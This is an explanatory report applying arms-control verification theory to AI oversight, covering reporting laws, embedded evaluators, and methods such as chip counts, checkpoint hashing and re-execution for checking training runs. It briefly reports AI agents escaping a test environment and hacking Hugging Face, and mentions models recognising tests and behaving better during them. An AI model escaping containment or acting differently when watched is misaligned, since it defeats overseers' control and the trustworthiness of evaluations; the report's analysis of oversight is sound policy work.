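Inspectors also make the opposite mistake and suspect an honest party. Suppose that 1 per cent of notices are false, that monitors raise an alarm over 90 per cent of the false ones, and that they also raise one over 5 per cent of the true ones. Out of 10,000 notices:

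| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False notices | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True notices | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. The monitors are fairly accurate, but true notices so outnumber false ones that even a small error rate produces hundreds of mistaken alarms. If 20 per cent of notices were false, about 82 per cent of the same monitors' alarms would be correct. How far an alarm can be trusted therefore depends on how often the parties lie, which nobody knows in advance.

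A government that treated every alarm as proof would make 495 false accusations, so it would do better to treat an alarm as a reason for a second check. If an independent check with the same error rates follows each alarm, 81 false notices and about 25 true ones fail both checks, so about 77 per cent of the notices that fail both are false. The checks have to be independent because a second analyst looking at the same blurred photograph may well repeat the first one's mistake.

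With the second check, the monitors miss 19 false notices instead of 10. Lippitz and Strait identify a similar danger in inspections of suspect sites. If a government will make an accusation only after inspectors confirm what its satellites detected, the host can avoid the accusation by moving the weapon or refusing entry. Adding inspections could then reduce the chance that a real violation leads to a response. But inspectors may also confirm a suspicion that was too weak to act on before, and an honest host can use an inspection to clear its name.

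False accusations also make honesty less attractive. Lippitz and Strait compare the four possible outcomes from the inspected country's point of view. Suppose it values them as follows:

- A successful violation is worth 1.
- Compliance that the other side accepts is worth 0.8.
- A violation that the other side discovers is worth 0.2.
- A false accusation is worth 0.

If monitors catch half of all violations, cheating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If they wrongly accuse 10 per cent of honest parties, honesty is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the country complies. If they wrongly accuse 30 per cent, honesty is worth only 0.56 and the country does better by cheating, even though the monitors still catch half of all violations.

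Monitors can always reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, and vice versa. To reduce both, they need better equipment, wider access or more time. Avenhaus argues that inspectors should choose a false-alarm rate just high enough to deter violations, and announce it in a way the other side believes.

### Enough time to act

For a notice to be useful, the other side must be able to inspect, judge the result and respond before the change is complete. If *N* is the notice period and *I*, *J* and *R* are the times needed for those three steps, the condition is

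*N* > *I* + *J* + *R*

The Vienna Document, a reasonable test case, requires 42 days' notice. Requesting and carrying out an inspection takes about three and a half days, the report can take another 14, and a query with two follow-up meetings can take up to six. Together these steps can take about 24 days, leaving 18 for a response. In that time a neighbour could move troops or call for outside help, though it could hardly raise a new army.

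Some changes take long enough that notice on the first day is sufficient. If *D* is the time between the start of a change and the point at which it does harm or becomes hard to reverse, the condition becomes

*N* + *D* > *I* + *J* + *R*

Large data centres usually take one to three years to build. In 2024, however, xAI got the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in about four months by using an existing factory building. The main training of a large AI model commonly takes a few months, and a developer can release the finished model within hours.

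The next table assumes that notice arrives on the first day and that inspection and judgement take 24 days, as in the Vienna example.

| Change | Assumed duration | Time left for a response |
|---|---|---|
| A brigade returns to the border | 3 days | None, the finding comes 21 days late |
| A company builds a data centre | 18 months | About 17 months |
| A developer trains a model on 10,000 chips | 100 days | 76 days |
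| A developer does the same training on 40,000 chips | 25 days | 1 day |
| A developer releases a finished model | A few hours | None, the finding comes about 24 days late |

Construction leaves inspectors by far the most time. Training leaves less, because a developer can shorten the run by adding chips, while the inspectors still need 24 days. They might need longer, since no inspectorate has a practised procedure for checking a training run. The developer might also start using an unfinished model before the run ends, which would shorten *D* further.

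Notice of a model's release leaves almost no time to respond unless it comes well in advance. A developer can still withdraw a released model that runs only on its own computers, but if the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, others can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. It would be safer to require notice at an earlier event, such as the end of training.

All of this assumes that a party gives notice. If it doesn't, the warning period starts only when somebody detects the change. If a satellite spots an undeclared data centre six months into an 18-month project, other parties have a year before it is finished, but an undeclared training run could be over before anyone knows about it.

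Checks during the year can reveal violations that monitors would otherwise find too late. Avenhaus considers a facility that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year, when they are certain to find any violation. Suppose a violation gains the host 1 unit for every month it lasts, and discovery brings a fixed penalty. With only the December inspection, the penalty has to exceed 12 units to deter a violation that starts in January. A reliable extra visit at the end of June lowers that threshold to 6, because no violation can then last more than six months.

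If the host cannot tell when the extra check takes place, a penalty of about 4.4 is enough. The inspector's best plan is to pick a date at random between January and mid-August, with later dates somewhat more likely. A satellite or a sealed sensor might be able to check a site without the host knowing when, but a host will notice a team of inspectors.

### What follows detection?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his colleagues focused too much on catching violators and too little on what would happen afterwards. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He made the case to a wider audience the following January in a Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?".

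*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's article and compares it with the events of the next forty years. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain and unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

Iklé divided the military measures into those that restore the balance and those that go further. If a country builds 100 forbidden missiles and its rival responds by building 100 of its own, the violator is no worse off than if there had been no treaty. If the rival fails to notice or respond, the violator gains an advantage. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A response that only restores the balance makes *L* roughly zero, so only certain detection would meet the deterrence threshold.

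A punitive response makes *L* larger, but it also burdens the injured country. Iklé wrote that this country must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The violator knows this and may expect the injured country to back down. It can also use delays, threats or denials to make a response less likely.

The threshold can include this doubt. Let *s* be the probability that a detected violation leads to the penalty, and suppose that the violator keeps its gain if it does not. The condition becomes

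*p* × *s* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response must still reach 20 per cent. If the injured country responds to half of the violations it detects, monitors have to detect 40 per cent of them. If it responds to a fifth, they have to detect every one. If it responds to less than a fifth, no amount of monitoring will deter the violator. The monitors in eastern Ukraine recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations, but the two sides had little reason to expect a penalty for further violations.

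Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé was about the tools available. Between the time Iklé wrote and 2001, the United States joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many of which had bodies to deal with suspected violations. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought sanctions had helped bring about the decisions Washington wanted.

But Roberts also found new reasons why governments might fail to act. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in enforcing North Korea's obligations, and East Asian states showed little interest in enforcing Iraq's. Governments also dispute evidence, especially when it comes from American intelligence. Sometimes they have good grounds, since the United States failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners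 were using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. But Roberts notes that arguing about evidence can also be more convenient than helping to punish a violator. An independent monitor's report makes the evidence harder to dispute, though it can't make a government willing to pay for sanctions.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the numbers to put into these formulas. A government does not publish what it would gain from cheating, and its own ministers may disagree about it. Lippitz and Strait admit that analysts cannot precisely define when a real country will comply, because governments have many parts and their values keep changing. The answers are hard to find even in hindsight. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) looks for them in four past cases, including interwar Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles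 and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. It lists questions for studying such violations, among them whether one side cared much more about the outcome than the other and why deterrence failed.

The objection rules out precise predictions, but negotiators can still use the formula in reverse to work out which governments a given system would deter. Inspecting 18 of 100 sites, which gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of five false entries, should deter any government that expects to lose at least 0.57 if caught for every 1 it hopes to gain. Negotiators can judge whether that covers most of the governments they are worried about without knowing the exact payoffs.

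It would not cover a leader who believes his survival depends on a secret weapon. If he values success at 20 times the penalty, he will cheat unless the chance that he will be caught and punished exceeds 95 per cent. Forty-five inspections would just reach that level, but only if every false site were on the list and the other governments were certain to respond.

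## What must AI developers report, and who checks it?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the largest AI models, including any that fail to report a very large training run. No American law requires such a notice. California makes developers report risks and incidents, New York will do the same from January 2027, and the federal government relies on voluntary promises. The officials who receive these reports have few ways to check them without the developer's help. Private evaluators therefore did much of the checking in 2026, and the developers set the terms of their access.

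| Rule | What triggers a report | When it is due | Who receives it | How officials can check or enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks | European Commission | Demand documents and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | At release | The public | Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
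| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Europe's two-week notice

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notice that the model is not dangerous. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep a technical file that includes the compute used in training. These duties took effect in August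 2025 and also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The notice can arrive well after training has started. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. The run passes 10²⁵ on the 29th day, so a developer that counts the notice period from that day can send its notice as late as the 43rd. If inspection and judgement take 24 days, as in the Vienna example, 33 days remain for a response before training ends. With 40,000 chips, the run passes the threshold on the eighth day, the notice is due on the 22nd and training ends on the 25th, three weeks before inspection and judgement could finish.

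Developers plan runs of this size well ahead, so the notice period should usually start earlier, when they know how much compute a run will use. But only a developer's internal documents would show when it knew this.

The Commission can demand such papers. If they don't settle the matter, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also make the developer restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The articles granting these powers do not provide for inspectors to visit a data centre and count chips. The compute total in a notice is the developer's own estimate, and the Commission would have to check it mainly against the developer's records.

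### Incident reports in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high as Europe's. The developer in the example would have to notify the EU about its run, but the run is too small for California to regulate. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

When a developer covered by SB 53 releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish its safety rules and follow them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. It does not have to report that a training run has begun.

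SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that can work on a task for long periods without human direction) escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this incident was reportable.

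California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the legal grounds include public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

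The lawsuit also describes how hard it is to check a developer after the fact. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas incompletely, providing public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages but withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The court has not yet ruled on this allegation. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI laboratory had faced the same problem.

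New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident once they determine that one has occurred. They must also register with the new office, which will publish a yearly report.

The fines in both states are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer would lose $4 million in business by reporting an incident. If it hid the incident and officials discovered it later, it would lose the same business and pay a $1 million fine. In the earlier formula, *g* is 4 and *L* is 1, so hiding the incident saves money on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 80 per cent. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion, the maximum European fine would be 300 million, and the threshold would fall to about 1.3 per cent. Reputational damage or a lawsuit like Bonta's could also make hiding an incident cost much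 more than the fine alone.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. This is consistent with NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), which reported that no law yet required outside evaluation of AI models. According to NPR, the EU recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, also addressed the auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, and SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Registering an auditor does not remove its conflict of interest if the developer can choose, pay and replace it.

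### Federal rules before and after January 2025

The United States briefly required companies to report on hardware as well as training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and what their safety tests had found.

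Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the peak rate used earlier. In September 2024, the department proposed quarterly reports that would include activities planned for the next six months. These reports would have given advance notice in the sense of the Vienna Document, but the department had no inspectors to check them. The order rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which makes wilful refusal to comply a crime. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its rule.

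The federal government has still intervened without a written standard. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of its model GPT-5.6 because of concerns about hacking, according to press reports summarised in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve customers one by one during a preview period. The government has more power if it can block a release than if it only receives notice, but developers cannot prepare for a test without defined criteria.

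On 29 September 2026, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed it. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company that ignores it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

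### Changes that nobody must declare

Only the European rules require developers to give notice when they reach a set compute total. In California and New York, compute determines which models the law covers, but developers report risks and incidents. These reports may be more useful to a state that wants to prevent accidents, because a FLOP total does not show whether a model has tried to escape. They are less useful for monitoring how much training is going on.

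| Change | Reports required by late 2026 | What can go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | None under these laws | The number, type and location of the chips |
| A new data centre | Yearly energy data in the EU, for sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Which chips are inside and what they do |
| A training run | EU notice above 10²⁵ FLOP | Smaller runs, and the machines used |
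| A new model in use | A public report in California at release | The date on which staff began using it |
| A pause in training | None | The start, the scope and the end |

The fourth row matters most for safety inside the company. Even in its quarterly summary to California, a developer does not have to give the date internal use began. It may also be unclear whether European law applies to a model that an American company never offers in Europe.

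A developer that announces a pause makes its own rules about what to say. If it resumes early, it breaks no reporting law.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose a customer.

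*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed these incentives. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat from 2009. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers assigned auditors to the others at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of those factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

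Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the false reports.

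The researchers changed several things together, so their experiment cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. The factories also had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could order the worst offenders to close. Without such a regulator, honest auditors might have had less effect on the smoke.

AI evaluators have a harder job than Gujarat's auditors, who knew what to measure and which limit applied. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, quoted by NPR, says evaluations become less reliable as they extend from a single model to groups of agents working together. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would catch an evaluator who skewed the results, but if the model recognised the test and behaved better both times, both teams would reach the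 same wrong result.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in?

Most of the best-known AI evaluators are non-profits, and some refuse money from the companies they examine. METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, is funded by donations and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, but it gets a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

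An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may be almost as cautious as one that depends on it for fees. Auditors in Gujarat could at least enter the factories they audited, whereas METR cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

The developer also controls the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days before release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. Several evaluators have adopted a standard which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law could change this.

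Outsiders got little time on site even after a serious incident. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at the company over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI in an unrelated case.) The three had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident. Their report still gave the public its best account of the attack, including details that could embarrass OpenAI.

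In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, which, as NPR points out, also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. An auditor with such a deal risks losing that business, as well as the audit fee, if its report is harsh.

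Anthropic later gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, which cites TechCrunch. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can tell the public what kind of information was removed. SecureBio, on a lower tier of the same programme, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

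OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is more limited.

| Evaluator | Main access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, close to employee access | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
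| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, some unreleased models, approved employees | As above, and OpenAI must confirm employees' statements unless Apollo can prove them independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected safety tests | As above, and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings for the public |

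Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work, and it must approve each member of the team. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

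The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because no outsider can test those models independently. The board committee will see the results, but it is part of the organisation being examined.

Critics focused on how the programme differs from what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that no standards for such work exist yet. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House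 accord, which requires less than Altman promised.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four evaluators were good choices but that Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. That clause is valuable, but OpenAI could still remove the evidence behind the finding.

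None of these arrangements has the features the researchers introduced in Gujarat. Each developer chose its own evaluators, and no outside body routinely repeats a sample of their work. Transluce and METR avoid the problem of direct payment by relying on donations, but these may not support enough evaluators for a whole industry. A levy on developers could fund a central pool, and a regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list.

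Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations can do the work and they specialise in different risks. METR has money but struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Developers would also object to giving strangers access to their most valuable secrets. A regulator could partly address that objection by vetting evaluators in advance. Repeat checks look easier to introduce, since a second team could rerun a few of the first team's tests without meeting anyone at the company.

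### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, and he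 denied doing so.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling, in NPR's paraphrase, "went beyond their work with an outside evaluation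 group". This implies that dealings with an evaluator were part of OpenAI's case, as the Wall Street Journal had also reported in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The disagreement is over whether the researchers broke the rules, and whether that was the real reason they were fired.

Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, the three researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, and METR declined to comment. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to talk to evaluators, is harder to test. Employees could conclude that talking to METR might be risky without knowing who is right.

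SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

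## How could a declared training run be checked?

When a developer notifies a regulator of a training run, it reports a computing total that it calculated itself. Researchers have designed several ways to check this total from inside the data centre, but most exist only as proposals or laboratory tests.

Suppose that a developer declares a run on 20,000 H100 chips, lasting 90 days, at a *utilisation* of 40 per cent. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the training. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 90 days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

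20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.776 million × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the 15th day but stay below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

A 10 per cent error in any of these numbers changes the total by 10 per cent. Inspectors can count chips and days, but they have to work out utilisation indirectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training.

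| Utilisation | Total for 20,000 chips over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 65% | 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With the same chips and dates, a developer that reached 65 per cent would cross California's threshold.

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm both that the declared run took place as described (correctness) and that the chips in known data centres did nothing else (completeness). Finding undeclared data centres requires other methods. The following checks apply to sites that inspectors already know about.

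| Check | What it tests in the notice | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | The 20,000 chips, and whether they stay in place | In use at nuclear sites, proposed for AI |
| Logs and saved copies of the model | The total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers keep them, but tools to prove them to outsiders are small prototypes |
| Re-execution | Whether the logged training really happened | Small experiments |
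| Recording of traffic | What entered and left the cluster, and when | A detailed design, not yet built |
| Power measurement | The 90 days, the utilisation and any other work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Security features on the chip | The software that each chip ran | Basic versions on sale, treaty versions proposed |

### Counting and sealing the chips

The developer would give inspectors a list of the serial numbers of all 20,000 chips and their positions in the building. The inspectors would choose entries at random and look for those chips. If 1,000 entries were false, a sample of 59 would include at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time. An error of 1,000 chips changes the total by about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

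If an agreement limits compute, a developer has more reason to leave chips off the list than to list chips it doesn't have. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the declared chips should fill 2,500 servers, which inspectors could count without opening any. Inspectors could also compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that would record the owner of every data-centre AI chip from the factory onwards. It would work much like New START's database of missiles, but manufacturers have already sold millions of chips without such a directory.

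Shavit would let inspectors examine a chip where it is installed, or have the owner remove the server's data storage and send the rest to a neutral site. The inspectors would check the serial number, read the chip's record of its activity and look for signs of tampering.

Seals and cameras would cover the time between visits. IAEA inspectors already use cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and they check the recordings on site. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres. Most data centres already have security cameras, but the developer controls them. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

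Cameras and building checks can show that 20,000 chips stayed in the building for 90 days, but not what the chips were calculating. Baker and colleagues therefore treat these measures as supplements to other methods.

### Logs and saved copies of the model

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*, so that training can resume after a fault. Shavit uses the term *training transcript* for these checkpoints together with the training data, in the order it was used, and the run's settings.

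The transcript gives a verifier a second way to calculate the total, without knowing the utilisation. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If the model has 500 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 20.7 trillion tokens, the total is

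6 × 500 billion × 20.7 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so this total implies 40 per cent utilisation, as declared. If the transcript accounted for only half as many operations, the implied utilisation would be 20 per cent. That could mean that the developer used its chips inefficiently or that the chips also did other work.

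The notice also has to specify which operations it counts. To save memory, chips often discard a result and calculate it again later. If they repeat one operation for every four that the rule of thumb counts, a run that the developer correctly declares as 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations actually takes 7.8 × 10²⁵.

A developer could rewrite its logs before an inspection, so verifiers want it to commit to them early. It can do this with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The developer could hand over a hash of each checkpoint during the run and keep the checkpoint secret. If a verifier later asks for the checkpoint, only the original file will match the hash.

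*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that hashes and signs the records of a training job, but it handles only simple tasks with tables and images. A valid signature shows only that the record has not changed since it was signed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that such systems move trust from the model to whoever signs the record. A rival government therefore gains little assurance if the developer signs its own logs.

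Shavit's scheme would connect the logs to the chips. At random moments, built-in software on each chip would briefly pause the work, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of it. In his main example, each chip does this once every ten days on average, so 20,000 chips would produce about 2,000 hashes a day. For every hash inspectors found, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the same piece of the model.

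Inspectors would need to visit only some of the chips. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. An owner of 100,000 H100s would need about 770 inspections a year for a limit of around 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 60 for a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶. These figures apply to a run that reaches twice the limit, because only copies from after the run passes the limit count as evidence.

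He also estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide at the lower limit, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, and it leaves out the staff needed to examine the transcripts. The required chip software does not exist.

### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier could in principle check whether a transcript is genuine by repeating the whole run, but this would need as much computing as the original. Shavit proposed repeating only some of it. In 2021, Jia and colleagues had published a method called *proof of learning*, which let a developer show that it had trained a particular model. Shavit adapted it to check compliance with rules on training.

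The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random. It loads the first, trains it on the data that the developer says came next and compares the result with the second checkpoint. If *W* is the developer's second checkpoint and *W′* is the verifier's result, the segment passes when

‖*W* − *W′*‖ < *ε*

The left side measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are, and *ε* is a small tolerance.

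Suppose the developer divided its 90 days into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes and the verifier re-ran 100 of them. That would be 1 per cent of the total work, or 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s with the same utilisation would take 18 days to do it. If 3 per cent of the segments were false, the verifier would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in a thousand were false, the chance would be below 10 per cent.

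The verifier would do better to re-run segments during training, because waiting until the end would mean spending 18 days on checks after the model is ready. Checking during training also reduces the storage needed, since 10,000 checkpoints at 5 terabytes each would fill 50 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the training data. A random number generated after the commitment then selects some of them, and the developer can delete the rest. Large language models may train on most of their data only once, so a treaty would probably need a draw every day. The developer would then keep about 560 terabytes of recent checkpoints, plus those already drawn.

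#### Will a genuine segment match?

Even a truthfully declared training run is hard to repeat exactly. Computers round off numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result, and thousands of chips working together may add them in a slightly different order each time. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that if a verifier re-runs training and gets a different hash, the mismatch "proves nothing".

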